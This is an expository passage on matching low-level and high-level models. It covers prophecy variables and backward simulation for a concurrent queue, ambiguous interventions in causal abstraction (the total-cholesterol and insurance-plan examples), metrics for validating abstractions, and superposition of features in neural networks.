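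Their remedy is a prophecy variable, an auxiliary variable that predicts something about the future. Lamport and Merz explain a simpler version with the running-average program. They make *out* the only visible variable, so receiving a number becomes an internal step. The high-level model is otherwise unchanged. The low-level model adds one step, undo, which discards the number just received and sets *in* back to *rdy* without producing an output. Receiving a number and then undoing it changes nothing visible, so both models allow the same outputs.

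Suppose the low-level model has just received 3. The right high-level state depends on what the low-level model does next. If it is about to produce an output, the high-level *in* should also be 3. If it is about to undo, *in* should still be *rdy*, because the high-level model cannot discard a number.

Lamport and Merz add a variable p whose value is either *do* or *undo*. An output step can occur only when p is *do*, and an undo step only when p is *undo*. After either step, p takes one of the two values again, as a new prediction. The function to the high-level model copies *num*, *sum* and *out*, and sets

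high-level *in* = *rdy* if p = *undo*, and low-level *in* if p = *do*.

Adding p does not change the visible behaviour. For every run of the original program, some sequence of values for p predicts it correctly, so no run is lost. If a prediction is wrong, the enlarged program stops before the step that would contradict it. The original specification already allowed the program to stop, so this adds no new behaviour.

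This example illustrates the method but does not strictly need a prediction. Lamport and Merz point out that one could instead add a step before each output and treat it as the moment when the high-level model receives the number. This works only because receiving a number is invisible.

For the queue, p could predict whether x or y will leave first. The critical state then becomes two states of the enlarged model. The state where p predicts y maps to ⟨y⟩, and the state where p predicts x maps to ⟨x, y⟩. The function exists again, but its value depends on p, which neither the array nor its past determines.

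### Backward simulation

One can also leave the low-level model alone and change the conditions on the relation. In the forward simulations used for the running average, every high-level partner of the current state must be able to match the next step. A backward simulation reverses this. In the version that Schellhorn and colleagues use, it has three conditions:

1. Every low-level state that a run can reach has at least one high-level partner.
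2. Every partner of a low-level start state is a high-level start state.
3. If the low-level model can step from s to s′, and the relation pairs s′ with u′, then it also pairs s with some u from which the high-level model can reach u′ with the same visible events.

We construct the high-level run backward, once the whole low-level run is known. We pick any high-level state that corresponds to the last low-level state, then work back to the start.

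Let the partners of the critical state be ⟨y⟩, ⟨y, x⟩ and ⟨x, y⟩. The enqueue of x has taken effect in the last two but not in ⟨y⟩. The table shows whether the third condition holds for the two steps that matter.

| Next step in the array | Queues paired with the new state | Earlier queues that lead to them |
|---|---|---|
| A dequeuer takes y from slot 2 | ⟨ ⟩, ⟨x⟩ | ⟨y⟩, ⟨y, x⟩ |
| A stores x in slot 1 | ⟨x, y⟩ | ⟨x, y⟩ |

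If a dequeuer takes y, the abstract state ⟨x, y⟩ cannot make the matching step, because its front item is x. A forward simulation would fail here, since it requires a matching step from every abstract state paired with the concrete state before the dequeue. A backward simulation only requires that every abstract state paired with the concrete state after the dequeue be reachable from some abstract state paired with the one before it.

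The relation is many-to-many because the critical state corresponds to three queues, and the queue ⟨y⟩ also corresponds to an array with y in slot 1, or with y in slot 5 after dequeuers have emptied the first four slots. Schellhorn and colleagues find the queues that correspond to a state by following every way in which dequeuers could empty the array. In one of their examples, the first slot holds a, the second is reserved for b but still empty, and the third holds c. If a dequeuer whose range covers all three slots has already passed the first, six queues are possible: ⟨a, c⟩, ⟨c, a⟩, ⟨a, b, c⟩, ⟨a, c, b⟩, ⟨b, a, c⟩ and ⟨c, a, b⟩. The order ⟨b, c, a⟩ is impossible because, although the dequeuer already under way could take b, any later one would start at the first slot and take a before c.

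### When these methods are certain to succeed

Abadi and Lamport prove a completeness theorem. Suppose the high-level model allows every visible behaviour of the low-level one. Then adding a history variable and a prophecy variable to the low-level model is enough to make a suitable function exist, under three conditions:

- The low-level model is machine closed. Its requirements about the long run, such as "every operation eventually ends", do not rule out any finite run that its steps allow.
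- The high-level model has finite invisible nondeterminism. Any finite stretch of visible behaviour leaves only finitely many possibilities for its internal states.
- The high-level model is internally continuous. If it forbids an infinite run whose visible part it allows, some finite portion of the run is enough to show this.

Abadi and Lamport allow a prophecy variable only finitely many values for each state of the original model, because a variable with infinitely many possible values can rule out runs that the model allows. For example, a counter might repeatedly add 1 and either stop at some point or continue forever. If a prophecy variable predicts how many steps remain, it starts at some natural number and falls by 1 at each step until it reaches 0, when the counter has to stop. Adding the variable therefore removes the endless run, which changes the counter's behaviour.

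In 1986, He Jifeng and colleagues had proved a related theorem, that forward and backward simulations together suffice for data refinement. In data refinement, one data type replaces another without producing any result that the original could not. Hesselink (2014) notes in *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications* that this theorem concerned terminating programs, and that the two papers do not cite each other or share any references.

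The 1986 proof places a third model, whose states are sets of high-level states, between the other two. For the queue, these can be the sets in the first table, if each queue also records which unfinished operations have taken effect. The visible events determine how one set leads to the next, so this middle model is deterministic. A forward simulation exists from the low-level model to any deterministic high-level model with matching behaviour, including this one. A backward simulation from the middle model to the high-level model then pairs each set with its members, because every queue in a later set comes from some queue in the set before.

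Schellhorn and colleagues show that backward simulation alone is sufficient for proving linearizability. A low-level model is linearizable exactly when a backward simulation connects it to a high-level model in which each operation starts, takes effect at a single moment, and ends. Both models must still record the history of starts and ends, but the proof needs no other history variable.

The theorem guarantees a relation for every linearizable implementation, however it stores its items, but that relation is not informative. It pairs a low-level state with every high-level state that its recorded history permits, and it ignores the contents of the array. To verify the queue itself, Schellhorn and colleagues construct a smaller relation that does use the array, and they check it with an interactive theorem prover. The correspondence is also not unique, since operations take effect as early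 as possible under the general relation and as late as possible under the smaller one.

Later theorems remove most of Abadi and Lamport's conditions. Hesselink replaces the prophecy variable with an eternity variable, which takes an arbitrary value before the run starts and never changes. He discards runs that contradict that value. This makes two of the three conditions unnecessary and weakens the third to requiring only that the high-level model may stop whenever the low-level one does. Lamport and Merz adapt his proof to a constant whose value is an entire run of the low-level model, so the function only has to look up the matching high-level state. They object that this defeats the purpose of the method, which was to replace reasoning about whole runs with reasoning about single steps.

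### A function into sets

A set-valued map is an ordinary function. It maps the critical state to the single set {⟨y⟩, ⟨y, x⟩, ⟨x, y⟩}, so it satisfies the definition of τ if the high-level states are sets of queues. Likewise, a stochastic map is a function if the high-level states are probability distributions.

A non-empty queue has one front item, but this set does not, since y is at the front of two members and x is at the front of the third. The claim about the system is now that the array implements a model of which queues are still possible. The array's visible behaviour is still that of a queue, but its critical state does not correspond to the single queue ⟨x, y⟩.

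Such a model can be more natural than a bare collection of sets. Lamport and Merz propose a specification of the queue that stores the items with only a partial order, which limits the order in which they may leave. Since the enqueues of x and y overlapped, the two items are unordered and either may leave first. Proving that the array algorithm implements this specification requires no prophecy variable. A prediction is still needed to prove that the partially ordered specification implements the usual queue, but that is a step between two high-level models and doesn't involve the array.

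They treat a second algorithm the same way. Several writers each have a register, and a reader must return a snapshot, meaning the values of all the registers at one instant. It reads through the registers repeatedly until two successive passes agree. If one writer changes its register during a pass, a later write by another writer can determine whether the reader returns the old value or makes further passes and returns the new one. The instant at which the read takes effect therefore depends on future writes. In the alternative specification, the high-level state includes a list of all the snapshots the reader could still return, and one is chosen only when the read ends. A history variable is then enough to define a function from the algorithm's states to the high-level states.

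### Early choices and neural networks

The queue is difficult because the high-level model fixes the order of x and y internally while the low-level model still leaves it open, and neither the low-level state nor its past determines what that order will be. An ordinary queue has to put x and y in some order once it contains both, but in the critical state that order depends on whether A or C acts first.

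Removing either cause makes the mapping from low-level states to queues a function again. The partially ordered specification does this by postponing the high-level choice. Alternatively, one could fix the schedule of the processes in advance and include it in the low-level state. "A acts next" and "C acts next" would then be different states, and each could map to its own queue.

A feed-forward network, which passes an input through a series of layers once, has no such undecided schedule. If it uses no random numbers, the activations that one layer passes forward determine everything that the later layers compute. If we call these activations a and all the later ones F(a), then a high-level variable that equals g(F(a)) for some function g is already a function of a, so no prophecy variable is needed.

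Suppose an algorithm chooses its answer in its first step, but the network computes the answer only in its last layer. The answer is still a function of the first layer's activations, because running the remaining layers on them produces it. But this function includes all the computation in those layers, so its existence is no evidence that the first layer already represents the answer. A high-level variable can also depend on information that the network has discarded, which is the same problem as with the running average.

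Both causes can also arise when a language model generates text. The model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), and a program typically draws one at random and feeds it back in. A high-level model might instead choose a complete ten-token sentence before printing any of it. The two models differ in the same way as those in Abadi and Lamport's example of displaying ten values, where the low-level model chooses each value only when it is due. Before the first draw, the activations determine how probable each sentence is, but not which one will appear.

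If the program always takes the most probable token, the sentence is a function of the network's state. If the program samples tokens instead, the sentence is a function of the network and the random number generator together, provided the low-level state includes the generator's seed, the number from which a computer calculates its pseudorandom draws. Unlike a prophecy variable, the seed is a real part of the machine, but it is outside the network, so in that case it would be false to claim that the network alone has already determined the sentence.

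## Total cholesterol: one high-level intervention with several low-level versions

Unlike the running average and the queue, the total cholesterol example has a function τ from low-level states to high-level states, which adds the amounts of two types of cholesterol, LDL and HDL. But an instruction to set the total to 200 does not specify how much of it should be LDL, and the two types affect heart disease differently. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines analysed instructions of this kind in 2004, calling them ambiguous manipulations.

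*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* uses the cholesterol example, and takes LDL to increase the rate of heart disease and HDL to reduce it. An invented risk score makes the problem easy to calculate. Let L and H be a patient's levels of LDL and HDL, T their total and R the risk score, with

T = L + H and R = 20 + 0.2L − 0.4H.

| Intervention | L | H | T | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
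| None | 120 | 60 | 180 | 20 |
| Raise LDL only | 140 | 60 | 200 | 24 |
| Raise both equally | 130 | 70 | 200 | 18 |
| Raise HDL only | 120 | 80 | 200 | 12 |

All three interventions set the total to 200, but one raises the score and the other two lower it. Replacing L with T − H gives R = 20 + 0.2T − 0.6H. At a total of 200, the score is therefore 60 − 0.6H, which still depends on HDL.

The weights are not medical estimates, and doctors dispute whether raising HDL protects the heart. The problem would remain even if HDL had no effect, because raising LDL would still raise the score while raising HDL would leave it unchanged.

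Each low-level intervention that sets both components produces one total, so ω is a function from low-level to high-level interventions. In the other direction, the correspondence is one-to-many. If the components are whole numbers, 201 different pairs add up to 200. In the three-voter district, setting the total to 2 also had several low-level versions, but they all had the same effect on the result.

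### The abstract invariance condition

The abstract invariance condition, which the chair's double vote violated, separates the harmless case from the harmful one. Its formal version applies to constructive abstractions. Take any two low-level states v and v′ that τ merges, so that τ(v) = τ(v′). For every context u and every group C of low-level variables that forms a high-level variable, the condition requires

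τ_C(f_C(v, u)) = τ_C(f_C(v′, u)).

Here f_C(v, u) stands for the values the low-level equations give the variables in C when their causes have the values in v, and τ_C is the part of τ that turns those values into a high-level value. Merged states must therefore lead to the same high-level values everywhere else in the model.

In the cholesterol model, suppose v has L = 140 and H = 60, v′ has L = 120 and H = 80, and both have the same value of R. Then τ maps both to the same high-level state. The equation for R produces 24 from v and 12 from v′, so the condition fails. R might have a different value in v itself, but that doesn't matter because the condition concerns what the equations would produce from each state.

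We can instead merge states with the same value of Q = 0.2L − 0.4H. Since R = 20 + Q, these states have the same risk score, and "set Q to 4" has an unambiguous effect on R. But whether a high-level variable is good enough depends on which of its effects the model includes. Suppose the model also includes a laboratory reading B = L + H. States with the same Q can have different values of B, so the high-level model would have to keep both Q and T. Together they determine the original levels, since H = (0.2T − Q)/0.6 and L = T − H. No two states can then merge, and the high-level model is no simpler than the low-level one.

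### Mapping interventions up or down

The difficulty might come from translating interventions in the wrong direction. Lorenz and Tull showed that interventions can be mapped in either direction, and they treat both in one framework based on category theory, a branch of mathematics about processes and how they combine.

For cholesterol, a downward abstraction maps "set the total" to "set LDL and HDL", and an upward one maps particular levels of LDL and HDL to a particular total. Lorenz and Tull prove that a downward abstraction yields an upward one when τ, the map from low-level to high-level values, reaches every high-level value. The upward abstraction applies τ to the values in the low-level intervention.

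They also prove that constructive abstraction is a downward abstraction between interventions that leave the values open. The two forms therefore express one requirement. For cholesterol it is that some function g satisfies

20 + 0.2L − 0.4H = g(L + H)

for all L and H. No such g exists, so changing the direction of the map does not help. A many-to-one ω is the normal result of merging states, and it causes trouble only if the merged versions have different effects.

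The upward form allows one further remedy, which is to make ω partial so that some low-level interventions have no translation. For the patient who starts with L = 120 and H = 60, R = 0.2T − 16 is correct for all allowed interventions if they change only LDL, and R = 92 − 0.4T is correct if they change only HDL. Each model is an exact transformation of the same low-level model with the same τ, but cholesterol is harmful in the first and protective in the second. A claim about "the effect of total cholesterol" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the total changes.

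### Choosing finer variables

The simplest response is to measure LDL and HDL separately instead of using the total. Philosophers have given the same reply to examples where a coarse variable seems to violate the Markov condition, which requires a common cause to account for the correlation between its effects. Beckers illustrates this with Wesley Salmon's pool example, in which a cue ball hits two balls, each lying at 45 degrees to its own pocket. If the model includes only whether a collision occurred, learning that one ball went in still changes the probability that the other did. Including the cue ball's exact momentum removes this dependence.

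Beckers's own example poses a problem for the reply. Y and A both copy a number X from 1 to 100, while Z records only whether X is at most 40, with 0 meaning that it is. "Set Z to 0" therefore has forty low-level versions, each with a different effect on Y, so the abstract invariance condition fails.

Beckers argues that if X is as fine-grained as reality allows, one cannot keep Z and add a second variable, W, to supply the missing detail. The argument relies on separability, which requires every combination of the variables' values to describe a distinct possibility. When Z = 1, Y can take sixty values, so W needs at least sixty values to determine which one Y takes. Those values of W must also be possible when Z = 0, which would require at least sixty distinct possibilities there. But Z = 0 only when X is at most 40, and X has only forty such values.

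This argument depends on the uneven split. If Z recorded whether X was at most 50, W could be the position of X within its half, from 1 to 50. Each of the hundred combinations of Z and W would then match exactly one value of X, and the model would be deterministic again. So whether a coarse variable has a realistic complement can depend on where its boundaries are.

Beckers grants that a wiser choice of variables would avoid the problem, but he argues that this advice has no practical use until someone gives a criterion for a wise choice that does not presuppose the result. A researcher may find real, separable variables, include every relevant cause, and still have a model that violates the Markov condition. He suggests looking for criteria for choosing variables instead of continuing to argue about whether the condition holds universally. One could escape his argument by denying that there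 is a finest level of description, but he doubts that anyone could defend this and thinks a theory of causation should not depend on it.

The abstract invariance condition is a possible but demanding criterion. Checking it requires the low-level equations, which a nutritionist doesn't have. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* notes that researchers usually assume the condition without being able to verify it, and that compressing data breaks it whenever the lost information matters later. A neural network's equations, however, are fully known, so a researcher can search directly for two merged states with different effects, although there are usually far too many states to check them all.

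### Measuring the error and weighting the versions

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, keep the coarse variable and measure the error it introduces. The error is the distance between the results of the two routes in the consistency requirement. Their basic definition takes the largest error over all allowed interventions and contexts, using the match between the two models' contexts that makes this largest error as small as possible.

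Suppose total cholesterol can be brought to 200 only by raising LDL alone or HDL alone. The true scores are 24 and 12, so the best single prediction is 18, with an error of 6. If HDL can instead be anywhere from 40 to 80 at that total, the scores range from 12 to 36, so the best prediction is 24 and the largest error doubles to 12.

A worst-case error can be too pessimistic if the worst version almost never happens. Setting a room to 70°F could in principle mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan makes a fairly even temperature much more likely. Beckers and colleagues express such knowledge as an intervention distribution, which gives the probability that each low-level intervention is the one that carried out a given high-level intervention. The expected error for a total of 200 is then

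Σᵢ P(i | T ← 200) × |Rᵢ − r|,

where i runs over the low-level versions, Rᵢ is the score that version i produces, and r is the high-level prediction. Suppose a clinic's treatment raises HDL in nine cases out of ten and LDL in the tenth. Predicting 12 gives an expected error of 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. Predicting the average score, 13.2, gives 2.16, because this measure favours the median over the mean.

Changing the probabilities can also reverse the apparent effect. If a treatment raises LDL with probability p and HDL otherwise, the average score is 24p + 12(1 − p) = 12 + 12p. The patient started at 20, so the treatment increases the average risk if p is greater than ⅔ and reduces it if p is smaller. These probabilities describe the treatment rather than the patient's body, so a new drug could change them without changing the equation for R.

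Beckers and colleagues also prove that if τ is constructive, one can always change the equations of the low-level model, while keeping its variables, so that the high-level model becomes an exact abstraction of the changed version. For example, a model in which risk depends only on total cholesterol exactly describes an imaginary body in which LDL and HDL have the same effect. Similarly, an algorithm that approximates a network through a constructive τ is exact for some other system with the same units and different equations. Changing the high-level equations instead is not guaranteed to work, and for cholesterol it cannot, since no equation gives R in terms of T alone.

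### Two distributions that are easy to confuse

A distribution over low-level versions can describe either what people observe or what they do. The probabilistic map that Beckers sketches needs both kinds of distribution. He calls the first kind inversion distributions because they go in the opposite direction to τ.

For cholesterol the two can easily differ. Suppose that among people whose total is naturally 200, half have L = 140 and H = 60, and the other half have L = 120 and H = 80. Their average score is 18. If the clinic treats patients to bring them to the same total, their average is 13.2. We could not calculate 13.2 even from complete data on the untreated population.

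The distribution over interventions is harder to justify. Setting the total to 200 amounts to a disjunctive intervention, which sets (L, H) to (140, 60) or (120, 80) or any other pair with that sum. Beckers's concern that precise probabilities need ad hoc assumptions comes from Judea Pearl, who developed the standard theory of causal models. Pearl considered disjunctive interventions for a single model in 2017, and Beckers expects the case of two models to be much harder. He also notes that the approach requires a deterministic low-level model and a stable τ, which may not exist for vague social concepts.

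The heater with a fan avoids this objection because the probabilities come from knowledge of how the heater works. The objection applies fully when only the instruction is specified.

### Projected abstractions

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* proposes a general way to choose the distribution and build a high-level model from it. In its main example, two insurance companies offer three plans. The companies approve 90% of claims under plans 1 and 3, and 10% under plan 2. Both give plan 3 to 50% of their customers. The first company gives plan 1 to 40% and plan 2 to 10%, while the second gives plan 1 to 10% and plan 2 to 40%. An analyst merges plans 1 and 2 as "cheap" and calls plan 3 "expensive".

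To determine the effect of giving everyone a cheap plan, the proposed method weights the versions by how often they already occur, given the direct causes of the merged variable. Here the only such cause is the company.

| Company | Share of its cheap plans that are plan 1 | Claims approved after setting the plan to "cheap" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4/0.5 = 80% | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% |
| Second | 0.1/0.5 = 20% | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26% |

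Each company has half the customers, so the overall rate is 50%. (The paper prints 59.6%, but that figure uses shares of 70% and 30%, which do not match the model it describes.)

The result is a projected abstraction, which keeps the coarse variable and moves the lost detail into a hidden variable. Here the hidden variable records whether a cheap plan is plan 1 or plan 2, and the equation for approval uses both variables. An algorithm constructs such a model from any low-level model and constructive τ, and the paper proves that the model answers every high-level query correctly, including counterfactual ones. The low-level counterpart of "set the plan to cheap" is now the weighted mixture of plans 1 and 2, so a correct answer means that the two levels agree about this mixture, not about either plan separately.

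Other mixtures would be equally consistent. One could ignore the company and choose plan 1 for half of all customers with cheap plans, since half of all cheap plans are plan 1. The overall rate would still be 50%, but the rate at each company would also be 50%, instead of 74% and 26%. Existing frequencies are a reasonable guess if a regulator requires cheap plans and lets each company choose which to offer, but a poor one if the regulator prescribes plan 2 or if a drug raises total cholesterol through HDL alone.

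### New arrows in the causal graph

The merge also changes which variables seem to affect which. In the low-level model, the company affects approval only through the plan, so fixing the plan removes the company's effect. In the high-level model, when the plan is fixed to "cheap", approval still differs by 48 percentage points between the companies. The high-level causal graph therefore needs a direct arrow from company to approval, though no separate mechanism connects them.

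The paper gives three rules for adding connections around a variable X whose merged values have different effects:

- If Z causes X and X causes Y, add an arrow from Z to Y. This is the insurance case.
- If Z and X share a hidden cause and X causes Y, treat Y as sharing a hidden cause with both of them.
- If X causes both Z and Y, treat Z and Y as sharing a hidden cause.

The last rule covers Beckers's example. Y and A both depend on the exact number, which the coarse variable leaves out, so they stay correlated, and the projected model represents this with a hidden common cause. The paper proves that the enlarged graph captures exactly the constraints that hold among the high-level variables. A researcher can therefore use ordinary methods on the high-level graph to decide which causal effects the available data can determine.

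Beckers would object to the hidden variable because it takes the value "plan 1" or "plan 2" even when the customer holds the expensive plan. The combinations (expensive, plan 1) and (expensive, plan 2) both stand for plan 3, so the four combinations of the two binary variables represent only three distinct possibilities. The hidden variable is useful for calculation, but it fails Beckers's test for a real, separable property of the system.

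Two experiments test the method on coloured images of handwritten digits, using generative neural networks arranged to follow a causal graph. In the first, the digit influences the image, and the image influences a label for its colour. The map τ reduces the image to one binary variable, light or dark. A network that used the original high-level graph could not learn the correct effect of shade on the label, however many samples it had. When the graph included the extra arrow, the error fell as samples increased and was lower than that of a network that worked on the full images.

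In the second experiment, digit and colour both cause the image and are correlated, so zeros are usually red and fives usually cyan. The networks had to generate images for three queries. Images of observed zeros should be red. Setting the digit to zero should produce zeros of all colours, because it breaks the correlation. Setting the digit to zero in images that originally showed a five should produce cyan zeros. An earlier method did this fairly well with a 16-dimensional representation of the image but failed with a binary one. The projected method succeeded with the binary representation.

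One binary digit cannot store a picture, so the rest of the image comes from a learned distribution over the images that share the same binary value. The experiment shows that a very coarse variable can support correct causal predictions if something else supplies the missing detail.

### Equations with several values

All these distributions require probabilities that a researcher may not have. Beckers's nondeterministic causal models don't need them, because their equations can return sets of values. If the possible versions are raising LDL alone and raising HDL alone, setting the total to 200 gives R ∈ {12, 24}. We can then conclude from the high-level model that the score might rise or fall from 20, but not which is more likely.

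This makes the ambiguity explicit, but it can lose information about how effects vary together. In the example with Y and A, each can take any of the values 1 to 40 when Z = 0, so separate set-valued equations allow 40 × 40 = 1,600 combinations. Only 40 can occur, because Y and A are always equal. Treating (Y, A) as a single variable would restore the constraint, but one could then no longer intervene on Y or A alone. Beckers's later probabilistic theory of counterfactuals does not cover this example either, because it assumes the Markov condition.

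A soft intervention gives a variable a new equation or distribution instead of a constant. The weighted mixture of insurance plans is a soft intervention because the chance of each plan still depends on the company. Riccardo Massidda and colleagues extended τ-abstraction to soft interventions in 2023 and found that ω may then not be unique.

Suppose a diet variable D affects total cholesterol, T, and D is 0 in every context. The soft interventions "T = 180" and "T = 180 + 20D" then produce the same outcome in every context, so a requirement that compares only outcomes allows either as the translation of a low-level intervention. Their outcomes would differ if someone also set D to 1. Massidda and colleagues propose a stricter definition under which ω is unique again. This definition determines which high-level equation corresponds to a low-level change, but it does not determine which mixture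 of LDL and HDL corresponds to an instruction that specifies only the total.

### Testing abstractions by sampling versions

Testing a proposed abstraction requires choosing which low-level versions to try. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation on ten simulated systems whose correct high-level account is known. The systems include a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, a 1970s microprocessor and a small transformer compiled from a sorting program. For each system, they also built deliberately wrong explanations.

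Scores based on matching outputs, on sensitivity to inputs or on information content did not reliably separate right from wrong. This last group includes the accuracy of probes. The measures that worked best compare the two levels under interventions. Méloux and colleagues introduce one called the causal abstraction error, which averages the disagreement over many sampled interventions. It has two versions:

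- Top-down sampling chooses a high-level intervention and then picks a low-level version that τ maps to it.
- Bottom-up sampling chooses a low-level intervention and applies τ to find its high-level counterpart.

Bottom-up and top-down sampling both give zero error for a perfect abstraction, but their errors can differ for an imperfect one because they test each intervention with different frequency. If LDL and HDL are each sampled uniformly from 0 to 200, bottom-up sampling tests totals near 200 much more often than totals near 0, while top-down sampling can test all totals equally.

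Méloux and colleagues then ran six controlled comparisons, each between a valid explanation and one with a subtle flaw. Only the causal abstraction error detected all six flaws, and only when they also disturbed the low-level variables that the explanation leaves out. Without that step, it missed two. An omitted variable that affects the outcome raises the same problem as HDL, because τ merges states that differ only in that variable even though their effects differ. In one comparison, however, the extra disturbances made the valid explanation look worse, which reduced the contrast with the flawed one.

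For most systems, about 30 sampled interventions were enough to tell valid from invalid explanations, but rare errors take more samples to find. In the sorting transformers, the wrong explanation failed only when the first item was the smallest, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list. Similarly, if one in a hundred sampled versions of the cholesterol intervention raises HDL and the rest raise LDL, a researcher needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the exception. A model that always predicts a score of 24 would have an average error of 0.12, although its largest error is 12. The average error is therefore a poor guide for someone who intends to use the rare version.

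The benchmark contains no valid but ambiguous abstractions. All its correct high-level models are deterministic and have a constructive τ, so the results show how well the measures detect a broken correspondence, but not whether a coarse variable with several dissimilar low-level versions can still be useful.

Interchange intervention accuracy, the usual measure for neural networks, detected only two of the six flaws. It checks agreement only at the output, and it takes the low-level versions of each intervention from runs on other inputs, so the choice of inputs determines the intervention distribution. Suppose two activations in a network behave like L and H, the output is R, and every test input gives H = 60. Then R = 0.2T − 16 for all of them, and an algorithm that computes its output from the total alone passes every interchange intervention. An input with a different H would reveal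 the error.

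## Superposition: more features than dimensions

In the cholesterol model, LDL and HDL both contribute to one high-level variable. Neurons are often harder to sort into groups, because one neuron may respond to several features and one feature may affect several neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as "written in French" or "mentions a dog". Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features.

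If two neurons each respond to both of two features, the relation between variables is many-to-many. The neurons' activations together may still determine both features, so the map between states can still be a function. The problem is harder when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, because different combinations of features can then produce exactly the same activations.

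### Polysemantic neurons and a change of basis

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example of the easier case. A network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should answer True only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons compute

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

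and it answers True if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

The high-level algorithm copies the inputs into V₁ and V₂ and checks that both are 1. Suppose we match V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂, and run an interchange intervention on V₁ with base (0, 1) and source (1, 1). In the algorithm, the intervention sets V₁ to 1, so the output is True. In the network, it sets h₁ to its source value of 0.60 and leaves h₂ at its base value of 0.94. These sum to 1.54, so the network outputs False.

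The match fails because both neurons depend on both inputs. Rotating the activations by 20 degrees gives new coordinates,

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂,

which equal x₁ and x₂ apart from rounding. If we copy y₁ instead of h₁, the network answers True. The same paper introduces distributed alignment search, which finds such rotations by gradient descent. It reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a network that compares two pairs of objects, and again on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another.

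In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues turn this into a general procedure. They first rewrite the network in new variables using a bijective translation, which has an inverse and so loses no information. They then sort these variables, instead of the neurons, into the separate groups that constructive abstraction requires. The translation may be a rotation or a nonlinear function, but it must allow each new variable to be set independently. Setting two variables must give the same result in either order, and setting one twice must leave only the second value.

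Polysemantic neurons are not enough to show superposition, because a rotation changes what each neuron responds to. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) instead defines superposition using feature directions, the vectors that features add to the activations. Features are in superposition if each direction overlaps with (is not perpendicular to) at least one other, and a single decoder can recover all the features' values to within a chosen average error. For example, two features with perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes make both neurons polysemantic, but they are not in superposition.

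### Three features in a plane

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If the features have strengths f₁, f₂ and f₃, the activation vector is h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃. The table shows h when each feature is either on, with strength 1, or off.

| Features on | Activation vector |
|---|---|
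| None | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) |
| 1 and 3 | (0.5, −0.87) |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) |

If at most one feature is ever on, the four possible states have four different vectors, so τ exists. It still exists if two can be on. If all three can be on, τ does not exist, because the first and last rows have the same vector. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every feature never changes h.

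*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. If the three features are amounts of red, green and blue, a dark red (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon (1, ⅔, ⅔) both give the vector (⅓, 0). Allowing at most two of the three colours in a mixture gives each remaining colour its own vector, but rules out salmon and white.

The relation is many-to-many if strengths can be any non-negative number and the high-level state records only which features are on. The vector (⅓, 0) then corresponds to both "only red" and "all three". Every other vector also corresponds to two high-level states, one with at most two features on and one with all three on. Conversely, "only red" corresponds to every positive multiple of w₁.

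Changing the vectors can avoid the collision if features are only on or off. If w₃ is 10% longer, turning on all three features gives a vector of length 0.1 instead of zero. All eight on/off states then have different vectors, so τ exists, although later layers must detect a small difference. If features vary in strength, no choice of vectors avoids collisions, because a linear map from three numbers to two always sends some nonzero combination to zero. With the longer w₃, that combination is approximately (1, 1, 0.91).

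A bijective translation can't help either, because two feature states that share an activation vector also share its translation. The three features also can't be set independently. Suppose we measure each feature by projecting h onto its direction, and set it by moving h along that direction. Starting from zero, setting feature 1 to 1 and then feature 2 to 1 leaves feature 1 at 0.25, while the opposite order leaves feature 2 at 0.25.

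Merging high-level states restored the function for the running average, but here it works only by removing a feature. If later layers receive only h and the network is right for every combination of strengths, then combinations with the same h must require the same output. Only the differences between strengths can then matter, and two differences determine the third. The merged algorithm therefore has two independent quantities, the same as the number of dimensions. If the task depends on all three strengths, for example because the network must detect whether any feature is on, the network must be wrong about some combinations.

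### Why training accepts collisions

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained toy networks to compress sparse features, which are rarely on, into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. The decoder used a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The networks gave some features their own dimension, put others in shared dimensions, and dropped the rest, depending on how often the features were on and how much each counted towards the loss. The shared arrangements included the triangle above and a pentagon of five features in a plane.

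An even smaller example from Shi and colleagues shows why it is useful for features to share a dimension. Two features, each independently on with probability p, are stored in one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder reads feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h), so it is wrong only when both are on, which happens with probability p². For p = 0.01, this decoder explains 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder explains only half for any p.

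These features therefore count as superposed, even though h = 0 has two readings. A stochastic map describes the situation better than a function. Given h = 0, the probability that both features are off is

(1 − p)² / ((1 − p)² + p²),

which is 99.99% for p = 0.01 but only 50% for p = ½. The network has the same weights in both cases, so these probabilities describe its inputs as much as the network itself.

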